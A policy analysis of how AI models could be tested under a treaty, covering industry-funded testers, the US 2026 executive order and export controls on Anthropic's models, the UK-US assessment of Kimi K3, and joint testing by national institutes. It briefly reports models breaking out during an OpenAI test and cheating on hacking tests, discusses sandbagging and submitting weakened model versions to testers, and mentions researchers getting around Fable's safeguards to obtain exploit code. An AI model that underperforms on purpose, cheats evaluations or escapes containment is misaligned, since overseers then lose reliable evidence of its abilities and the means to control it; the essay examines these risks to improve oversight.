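The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares industry funding to the credit ratings that failed before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The comparison is only partly fair, because an issuer that disliked its rating could try another agency, but a developer would have no alternative to the standards body. If every company paid according to a fixed formula, none could reward a favourable result, much as plants in Gujarat could not reward auditors paid from the central pool.

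But a central pool doesn't protect against an interest that all the companies share. Every developer might gain from a higher threshold or easier tests, so control over the definition of a covered model is especially valuable to them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that the testing under Hassabis's plan would help define which models count as frontier models. Companies would then be funding the body that helps decide which of them it supervises. Clark sees the plan as part of an emerging industry consensus.

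FINRA's safeguard is a board with more public members than industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations paper reports concerns that the public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. It proposes separating the funding as well, so that AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This addresses the shared interest better than a public majority alone, because it protects the choice of tests even if industry money influences other parts of the system. It wouldn't guarantee testers access to models, which companies currently grant at their own discretion, one release at a time.

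Government supervision would be less reassuring under a treaty than within one country, because governments have their own interests in how a model scores. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, even American allies are likely to hesitate to accept an industry-funded US body as an arbiter of international standards.

### Dividing the work

Some parts of a test need more independence than others. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a study from the University of Oxford's AI governance programme, consider four ways to produce a test. A government can develop it alone or with contractors, outside groups can develop it with grants, or AI companies can develop it themselves. For each test, the researchers first ask who is able to develop it, and then which of those candidates is suitable, given conflicts of interest and other factors.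 Starting with ability makes sense because an impartial tester who misses much of what a model can do can still reach the wrong answer.

For a coverage decision, this approach suggests that developers should count their own training computation, as they already do under the EU's AI Act. Governments are best placed to write tests that rely on secret knowledge, such as weapons design. Grant-funded outside groups could write most of the other tests, including the hacking tasks in the earlier example. No one the developers pay should set the pass mark. A second team should repeat the elicitation for any model that scores near the threshold.

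Developers could still help with elicitation by showing testers how to get the best performance from a model. Testers can usually trust advice that raises a score, just as a regulator can usually believe a company that says its own model is covered by the treaty.

### The developer still chooses the model

Of the safeguards in this section, random assignment, repeat measurements and pay that doesn't come from the tested company have the strongest evidence. No comparable experiment supports the right to disclose redactions, but it did let the public learn how much was missing from METR's November assessment. The right would be worth including in a treaty because it reveals few of a developer's trade secrets and makes it harder to pass off a partial account as a complete one.

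All of these safeguards apply after the tester has received a model. In Gujarat, the auditor and the engineers who repeated the reading visited the same plant, but a developer has many versions of a model and can choose which to submit. It could hand over an early version, or one it had trained to perform badly on hacking tasks, and keep a stronger one. A randomly assigned tester with no financial interest would then honestly report a score of 44, and a repeat test on the same version would confirm it.

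The choice of which model version to test matters even when nobody intends to deceive. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from the wider access it recommends, but the timing supports its argument, since the models broke out during a test inside OpenAI.

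Embedded staff are more likely to notice that something is missing, because they can compare the submitted model with internal records and ask the people who trained it. But they still depend on the access the company gives them. OpenAI has agreed to show Transluce "a handful" of models, and METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Anthropic's broader access makes it harder to hide a model from METR, but a determined company could keep the project on separate systems and tell only the staff who needed to know. To rule this out, a treaty would need technical proof that the tested model is the one in use, and a way to find models that nobody has submitted.

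## A government decides in secret: the United States order of June 2026

An outside tester sees only what the developer agrees to show it, but a government can back its requests with law. The United States began building a government system for testing models on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Within a month, the government had forced two American models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third.

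### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order concerns one danger, a model's ability to break into computer systems. It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified benchmarking process and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, who must consult White House and cybersecurity officials. It is somewhat unclear whether the phrase means setting the threshold or ruling on each model. The order names no other decision-maker, and the law firm Ropes & Gray describes the NSA as the gatekeeper.

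The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

Unlike a coverage decision under a treaty, a designation imposes no duties by itself. A developer could learn that its model is covered and release it the next day without breaching the order. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, and under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created a permit system this way, because the order cites no statute that would allow one. But section 3(c) limits only section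 3, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

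According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable's safeguards. The researchers prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

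Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. No such analysis appears to be public.

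On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised government evaluators earlier access to its models, help from its staff and computing power for their tests. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This makes it harder to understand why the old ones had justified a shutdown.

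In its account of the fix, Anthropic mentions changes to the safeguards but not to the underlying model. Commerce therefore judged the risk of the model as customers received it, whereas the NSA's threshold concerns what a model can do. A treaty's drafters would have to choose between these two standards. If safeguards count, a model could move in and out of coverage each time its filters are updated. The EU avoids this by generally ignoring safeguards.

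On 25 June, while the controls were still in force, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first such request to an American developer before a release. The next day, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the companies' names with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of access process "the long-term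 default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The government intervened both times before its own deadline for setting a threshold, so neither intervention could have been based on the order's finished procedure. No published ruling shows that the NSA Director had designated any of the three models.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. As Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. The official replied that the government had no duty to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. The next day, officials presented the framework to invited companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so even those companies have to rely on memory.

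The public knows about the framework from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios. *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Submitted models go into high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several agencies take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This makes the government less likely to test a different model from the one the public gets, but it does not address dangers that arise earlier in development.

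The definition was no clearer a month later. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect relying on companies to recognise when they were making a frontier model. This works well enough for the three or four leading developers, but a company just behind them can't tell whether the process applies to its next model. Semafor reported concerns that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they know too little about the terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the companies that have read the rules are large.

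The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement between the two sides. A month later the framework was still unpublished, and there appeared to be no public list of covered models.

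### Speed, secrecy and legal power

A government can act on its own developers faster than anyone else. Lutnick's letter came three days after the models' release, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble between Amazon's findings and the order. If Fable had been helping criminals break into hospitals, a process lasting months would have been too slow to help. But some of this speed came from skipping checks. Kessler told the committee that a letter of this kind doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. Lifting the controls took the government 18 days, compared with about a day to impose them.

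Classified tests also have advantages. An intelligence agency can build tasks from unpublished software flaws, which avoids contamination. A developer that doesn't know the pass mark can't aim just below it. Governments also have secure buildings, cleared staff and long experience of guarding secrets, which matters if the "access" in the order includes model weights. The order doesn't define "access", but the reported storage rules suggest that at least some copies leave the developer's ordinary systems.

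The June events also suggest that a home state doesn't always protect its developers. A government that wanted only to help its own industry would not have shut down the newest product of a leading American company. Governments also fear cyberattacks, and that fear can outweigh commercial interest. Still, the controls targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate the two groups. The case shows that a home state will act when it sees a danger to itself, but it is weaker evidence that the state would accept the same harm to its industry to protect other countries.

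A national authority's most obvious advantage is its legal power at home, but that power was less certain here than Anthropic's quick compliance suggests. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. It also isn't clear that Anthropic was exporting anything. Customers receive answers to their prompts, not the model's weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions, which is called distillation. But the same rules exempt compiled software when a foreigner receives it inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An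 Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the directive on 23 June.

### Criteria, appeals and politics

Critics from different political camps have called the result a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the case from the left, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the programme involuntary in June. Kessler's testimony to the committee supports them. He said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. A company that hears this from the official who controls its exports will probably not see the pathway as optional.

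Because the government published no criteria, outsiders can't rule out political motives. Anthropic had tried to restrict the uses of its models, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A senior Pentagon official publicly called its chief executive a liar. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect animosity, though his own argument doesn't depend on it. But two weeks later the White House made its request to OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Pentagon, and that points to a general worry about hacking. The Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of a long record of retaliation, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. With a public threshold and a published score, outsiders could check whether the government had treated two similar models alike.

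A developer that disagrees has little to appeal. Section 5(c) rules out a claim based on the order itself. A company can still challenge an export control under other laws, as Legion LegalTech is trying to do, but an informal request such as the one to OpenAI leaves no decision for a judge to annul. The EU's procedure is slower and has its own gaps, but it produces a decision with reasons and a deadline for challenging it.

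The administration argues that informality lets it work out the details with the companies and avoid heavy regulation. Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". There is also a good reason to hide the test tasks, which could teach attackers about unknown flaws. But that reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. Publishing who decides, how long they may take and how a developer can object wouldn't help attackers, and the order doesn't classify those parts.

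Some of the critics want to keep national testing and give it a legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian-led body (Fortune, 2026). Rasser proposes a review agency created by statute, with emergency powers designed for the purpose, and wants allies eventually to accept one another's reviews.

### Users in other countries

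The letter of 12 June blocked foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, Axios reported that day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Three days after the launch, the British government was among those that needed an American licence to use the model. In a treaty dispute, a home state with the same power could cut off a challenging state's access just when that state wanted to check a result.

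In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) compares the episode to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme didn't apply to US citizens, which implied that it might apply to everyone else. In 2026, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own, many of which began before the June order. If such projects succeed, a treaty would have to cover more home states, each able to keep its own threshold secret.

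### What another government could learn

Suppose a treaty left coverage decisions to each home state and the United States used its present system. If a new American model went on sale without any announcement, another treaty party couldn't tell whether the NSA had found the model below the threshold, had found it above the threshold and finished its review, or had never seen it because the developer didn't volunteer. The other party would learn a little more from a withdrawal, but even Anthropic received no specific explanation in the June letter.

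An official statement that the model was exempt would add little. Because the tasks are classified, the challenging state couldn't compare results question by question, as the two institutes in the earlier example could. It also wouldn't know the pass mark, how many attempts the testers allowed or whether they had removed the safeguards. It would have to decide whether to trust the NSA, whose main jobs include spying on foreign governments.

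The system would also leave many models without a decision. The framework excludes open models and depends on companies that want Washington's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that," a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. CAISI tests Chinese models, but separately from the framework. Ropes & Gray adds that a foreign developer that submitted a model to an American intelligence agency might alarm its own government.

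It is unknown whether the framework stops an American developer from sharing a model with a foreign government. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners; the EU declined to comment and the UK didn't respond. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unanswered. The order does not ban such sharing, but it gives the US government a role in choosing who gets early access and lets it see covered models before the other partners do. The provision for sharing the NSA's assessments mentions developers and researchers, but not allies. The order also allows for nondisclosure terms, and if those cover the test results, a developer might be free to show UK AISI its model but not the NSA's findings.

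## Two governments test a foreign model: Kimi K3

A government can sometimes test another state's models without that state's help. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* relays Moonshot's claim that K3 performed about as well as the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI tested how well K3 could break into computer systems and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July.

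### The access and the tests

The institutes tested K3 before its weights were public, and their report doesn't explain how they got access. It states only that they ran a selection of their tests because of the "hosting setup". Unless Moonshot gave them the weights early, they must have used a copy running on someone else's computers.

CAISI had more control when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to rule out mistakes in its setup. The K3 report describes no such check. A tester that uses a foreign developer's service also has to send its tasks to that developer, so any secret tasks are no longer secret. That may be another reason the list of tests for K3 was short, though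 the institutes don't mention it.

One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. A model earns marks for each stage it reaches on the way to a working attack, so its score is the share of available marks it earns, not the share of tasks it solves. The other test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

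| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | None reported | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two models in earlier tests |

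The report doesn't name the American models included in these averages. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, dated 8 July, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the highest ExploitBench score, 57.2%, so the average of 76.2% must come from newer models, different settings or both. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, presumably with the developers' help, since the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

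### How precise the scores are

The institutes show 95% intervals only as bars on their charts. CAISI's earlier report gives a standard error of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. If K3's standard error was similar, its 95% interval runs from about 30% to 34%, and the 44-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The network result is much less certain, because one success in ten attempts gives a 95% interval for the true success rate of below 1% to about 45%.

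These intervals don't include the effect of the tester's choices. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24.4% in the joint report two weeks later. If both scores are equally precise, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so something other than chance probably caused it. The joint report doesn't mention the difference.

The institutes also call their results preliminary and say that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. They note that the simulated network had no defenders, didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and had a path deliberately built in for the attacker, so a real company would be harder to break into.

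### Behind the leaders is not below a threshold

The report's main finding is that K3 performs "significantly below" the leading models. Whether a treaty covered K3 would depend on a fixed threshold, which a model can exceed while still being well behind the leaders. If a treaty covered any model able to complete the network attack unaided, K3's one success would be enough to include it. If the treaty required success in half of all attempts, K3 would probably be exempt. The first standard is closer to an attacker's situation, because an attacker can try again. At a true success rate of 10%, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

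A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. A success proves the model can do the task, unless the answers leaked or the model cheated, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task with those prompts, tools and limits. The score is therefore only a minimum for the model's ability.

UK AISI acknowledged this problem that month in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which states that its setup probably underestimates open models slightly because the testers didn't adapt it to them. The paper adds that when a model stalls partway through a network attack, testers can't tell from the record whether it lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going. Better tools might fix the planning problem without any change to the model.

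The token limit may also have lowered K3's score. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports an argument by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, that K3 is less of a bargain than it looks because it uses more tokens. If so, K3 got less work done with 100 million tokens than an American model did. A tester can check for this by raising the limit until the score stops improving, but the joint report gives K3's results at only one limit.

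If a treaty set its threshold at 50% on ExploitBench, K3 would be 18 points short. GLM-5.2's score moved by 3 points between the two reports, and CAISI found that its maths scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Changes of that size wouldn't bring K3 to 50%, so a tester making an ordinary effort may well have found it below the threshold. But further training can raise a score much more than a better prompt can, and anyone who downloads the weights can try it.

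The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why K3 might have had a lot to gain from such training. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught K3 programming but not much about attacks. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers disputed the accusation, pointing to a lack of evidence. Weak elicitation could also have produced the low score.

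### After the weights came out

UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open models once it could download the weights. Moonshot posted them on 27 July, but no such retest appears to be public. The institutes updated their joint report on 12 August without explaining what had changed.

UK AISI did test K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. It was the first open model to reach that level. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot had even tried to make it worse at hacking.

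This doesn't prove that K3 was stronger in July than its score suggested, because Moonshot put a lot more computing power into the new version and the simulated networks were different. But in only about three months, the company went from a model far behind the leaders to one that matched an American model released in June. If a treaty had exempted K3 in July because of its 32.2% score, the exemption would soon have been out of date. Under the EU's rule on versions of a model, the Commission would have had to look again at K3's status.

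### Uses for a low score and for a high one

The assessment quickly became part of an American political argument. Lutnick, whose Commerce Department includes CAISI, cited it publicly. Sacks backed him, writing that the panic over Kimi had to stop and that American models were still ahead, which he credited to Trump's light regulation. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about a week earlier, Sacks had described K3 as showing "how you lose the AI race" and warned against regulation at home. He recommended much the same policy whether K3 looked strong or weak. *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (CNA, 2026) reports that the president was facing pressure that week to respond to the success of Chinese models, so the low score was also convenient for him.

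Other Americans could make use of a high score. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes using test results to decide which Chinese models American companies may not host. It also calls for direct action to "degrade" China's AI developers. Under a treaty, a high score could help do that by placing a Chinese developer's model under burdensome duties.

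A government that tests a rival's model can therefore have a conflict of interest. It gains from a high score if it wants to restrain the rival, and from a low score if it wants to reassure its own public or avoid regulating its own industry. Outsiders may not know which motive is stronger at the time. There is no evidence that either motive affected K3's scores, and Britain's involvement would have made it harder to distort them quietly.

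A government can also mislead without changing any scores, by choosing which results to publish. According to a firsthand account in Just Security, CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. The K3 results came out a week after the model did. A treaty could require testers to announce each test in advance and publish the result by a fixed date, whatever it is.

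### CAISI's record on Chinese models

K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from UK AISI, according to Just Security, but CAISI had been testing Chinese models for longer. In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was behind the leading American models. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, K2 Thinking scored 40.0%, the same as the older DeepSeek V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

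That evaluation also measured how often the model repeated Chinese Communist Party positions and how many people had downloaded it. The US government has reasons to want this information, but the information is irrelevant to whether a model is dangerous enough for a treaty to cover. An institute that includes such measurements in a capability evaluation will find it harder to convince the Chinese government that its capability scores are neutral.

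Just Security calls US testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". CAISI notes that its scores on one software engineering test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets. If the gap is similar for every model, CAISI's ranking is still informative. But a treaty that covers models scoring above a fixed threshold would exempt some models based on CAISI's scores that it would cover based on another evaluator's.

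Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government appears to have replied publicly to the K3 assessment. President Xi Jinping's call for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation", reported in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), came on 17 July, before the results were out. The silence doesn't show that China accepts the method, because the assessment gave it little reason to object. It imposed no duties and found that a Chinese model was poor at hacking. China would have had much more reason to object if the institutes had found K3 above a treaty threshold.

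### Open weights and closed ones

Once Moonshot had published K3's weights, neither it nor China could stop a foreign government from testing the model, removing its safeguards or training it further. TechInformed reports that the licence permits use and modification, and that its extra conditions for large businesses don't apply to internal use. The tester still needs a lot of hardware, because K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each.

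Testing a model after its weights are published comes too late to keep it from spreading. A treaty could still place duties on the developer or on companies that host the model, but nobody can recall the copies. The K3 assessment came out four days before the weights did, but even if the score had been alarming, neither institute had the authority to stop Moonshot from publishing them.

A Chinese institute couldn't have run the same tests on the leading American models without help. The developers keep the weights private, so the institute would have had to use the public services, where safeguards block many hacking requests. The companies would also have had to accept it as a customer, and the export controls of June 2026 showed that the US government can cut off foreign users overnight. The institute would have had no access to the developers' strongest unreleased models.

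If a treaty let any state start a coverage decision with its own test results, the rule would mainly burden countries whose companies publish their models' weights. At present that would favour the United States over China. It would also give Moonshot a reason to keep its next model closed, and foreign testers would then need the company's permission to test it.

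## Joint tests by national institutes, and which states are able to test

The British and American institutes published a single set of scores for Kimi K3, so their report can't show how closely two institutes agree when each runs a test itself. NAAIMES, the network of government institutes behind the testing guide discussed earlier, has compared its members' methods since November 2024 and provides better evidence. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the current name and Britain's role as coordinator.

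The network has published three joint exercises, and two of its members later ran a fourth.

| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests | Largest difference found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, reading and languages, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | 9.4 points between institutes |
| Safeguards in ten languages, 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | AI grader and humans disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers |
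| Agents: leaks, fraud and hacking, 2025 | Unnamed; two per strand | Singapore for leaks and fraud; UK, EU and Australia for hacking | AI grader and humans disagreed on up to 41% of tasks |
| Agents handling private data, 2026 | Three, unnamed | Singapore, South Korea | 23.3 points between institutes |

### Where the differences came from

Some gaps between institutes' results came from mistakes. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how three institutes gave the same school maths problems to Llama, an open model from Meta. Singapore's institute recorded a score of 89.9% and the American institute 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, and found that they had set different length limits and extracted the model's answers in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, and the gap between the highest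 and lowest scores fell from 6.5 points to 1.6.

The two teams got different scores on the reading test, though neither had made a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time on its prompts, while the British team gave basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test and 73.3 in the British one. The stated margins were less than half a point each, so adding more questions wouldn't have closed the gap.

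Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the AI grader often passed answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. Translation also changed what some questions tested. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested piracy for the Canadian team, because the copyright expired in Canada in 2016. National law would rarely affect a hacking test, but it could affect a test on fraud or privacy.

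Testing agents, which use software tools over many steps, left more room for error. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions for one hacking task said to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faulty test machines in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Changing the prompts or removing a tool made little difference overall. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's, so identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison.

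The widest gap appeared when two institutes built their test software separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) used the same 12 tasks, three models, AI grader and marking criteria in Singapore and South Korea. In one task, an agent had to handle a refund request without revealing that the customer was on a watchlist. On the six tasks Singapore designed, one model completed 58.3% of runs without error in Singapore's set-up and 35.0% in South Korea's.

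Each institute ran the model 60 times on these tasks, so the gap is about 2.6 standard errors. But it is the largest of six such comparisons, and the other five gaps are all below 5 points, so luck may explain part of it. The set-ups also differed in their limits on the length of a run and in how the agent communicated with the simulated user. The researchers didn't isolate which difference mattered.

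The scoring rule magnified the gap because a run failed if it missed a single correctness criterion. The model met 91.3% of the individual criteria in Singapore and 85.6% in South Korea. Rules for unfinished runs also affect scores. On the six Korean-designed tasks, Singapore excluded five of this model's runs because they hit the limit. Counting them as failures would have lowered the model's score in Singapore from 36.4% to 33.3%.

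### How much disagreement a threshold must tolerate

These exercises are too few to give a reliable figure, but they suggest that competent institutes' scores can differ by 5 to 10 points on simple questions and occasionally by more than 20 on agent tasks. The difference on agent tasks matters more for a treaty because hacking is an agent task. The gap between 44 and 57 in the earlier example could easily arise even if both sides acted in good faith.

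A treaty would do better to require a joint check of models that score within 10 points of the threshold than to leave them undecided. In the joint check, the two institutes would have to exchange code and logs, a step that removed most of the gap in the maths test. Leaving the models undecided would not resolve the dispute, because with a threshold of 50, the range would include both 44 and 57.

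A joint check wouldn't have settled the reading test, because the institutes disagreed about how much effort to put into it. The treaty needs a rule on which score prevails in such cases. If a score shows only the minimum a model can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) also argues, the higher score should prevail, as long as the model didn't cheat to get it. Someone would have to check for this, since UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

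Taking the higher score also biases the result slightly upward. If two independent tests of the same model each have a standard error of 5 points, the higher score will be 2.8 points too high on average. The bias grows with the number of institutes, so a treaty should limit how many times a challenging state can test a model before submitting its highest score.

Agreed methods would help, but the network has only started on them. In its July 2026 guide, NAAIMES asks testers to score all models in the same way but lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. The guide does not cover agent tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will give particular attention to agents in their next round of guidance.

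### Who can run a difficult test

The network's ten members differ in their ability to test. Only UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests in 2025, while Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The United States isn't listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the testers used CAISI's version of one hacking test.

UK AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Other institutes are hard to compare because recent figures are scarce. In its 2024 budget, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, which is less than a tenth of UK AISI's funding per year. That year, the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor. The EU's safety team has the 36 or 38 staff mentioned earlier. For Japan, Singapore and South Korea,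 the joint exercises are a better guide to testing ability than budgets are. Singapore ran most of the 2025 tests for the whole group, and by 2026 South Korea could build its own agent test.

Better-funded institutes don't necessarily have more legal power. The EU AI Office has a small team, but it can demand access to a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. UK AISI gets access to models before release by working with companies, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's research as a way to inform policy. CAISI also depends largely on cooperation, though the Commerce Department's export controls give companies a reason to cooperate. The Canadian, Japanese and Singaporean institutes appear to have no power to compel a foreign developer to hand over a model.

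India and China are outside the network. India announced a safety institute in 2025 that spreads its work among universities and other partners. Several Chinese bodies test models, including the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. China's internet regulator can require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, a power that most Western institutes lack. But much of that assessment covers political content, which has little to do with dangerous capabilities such as breaking into a power grid.

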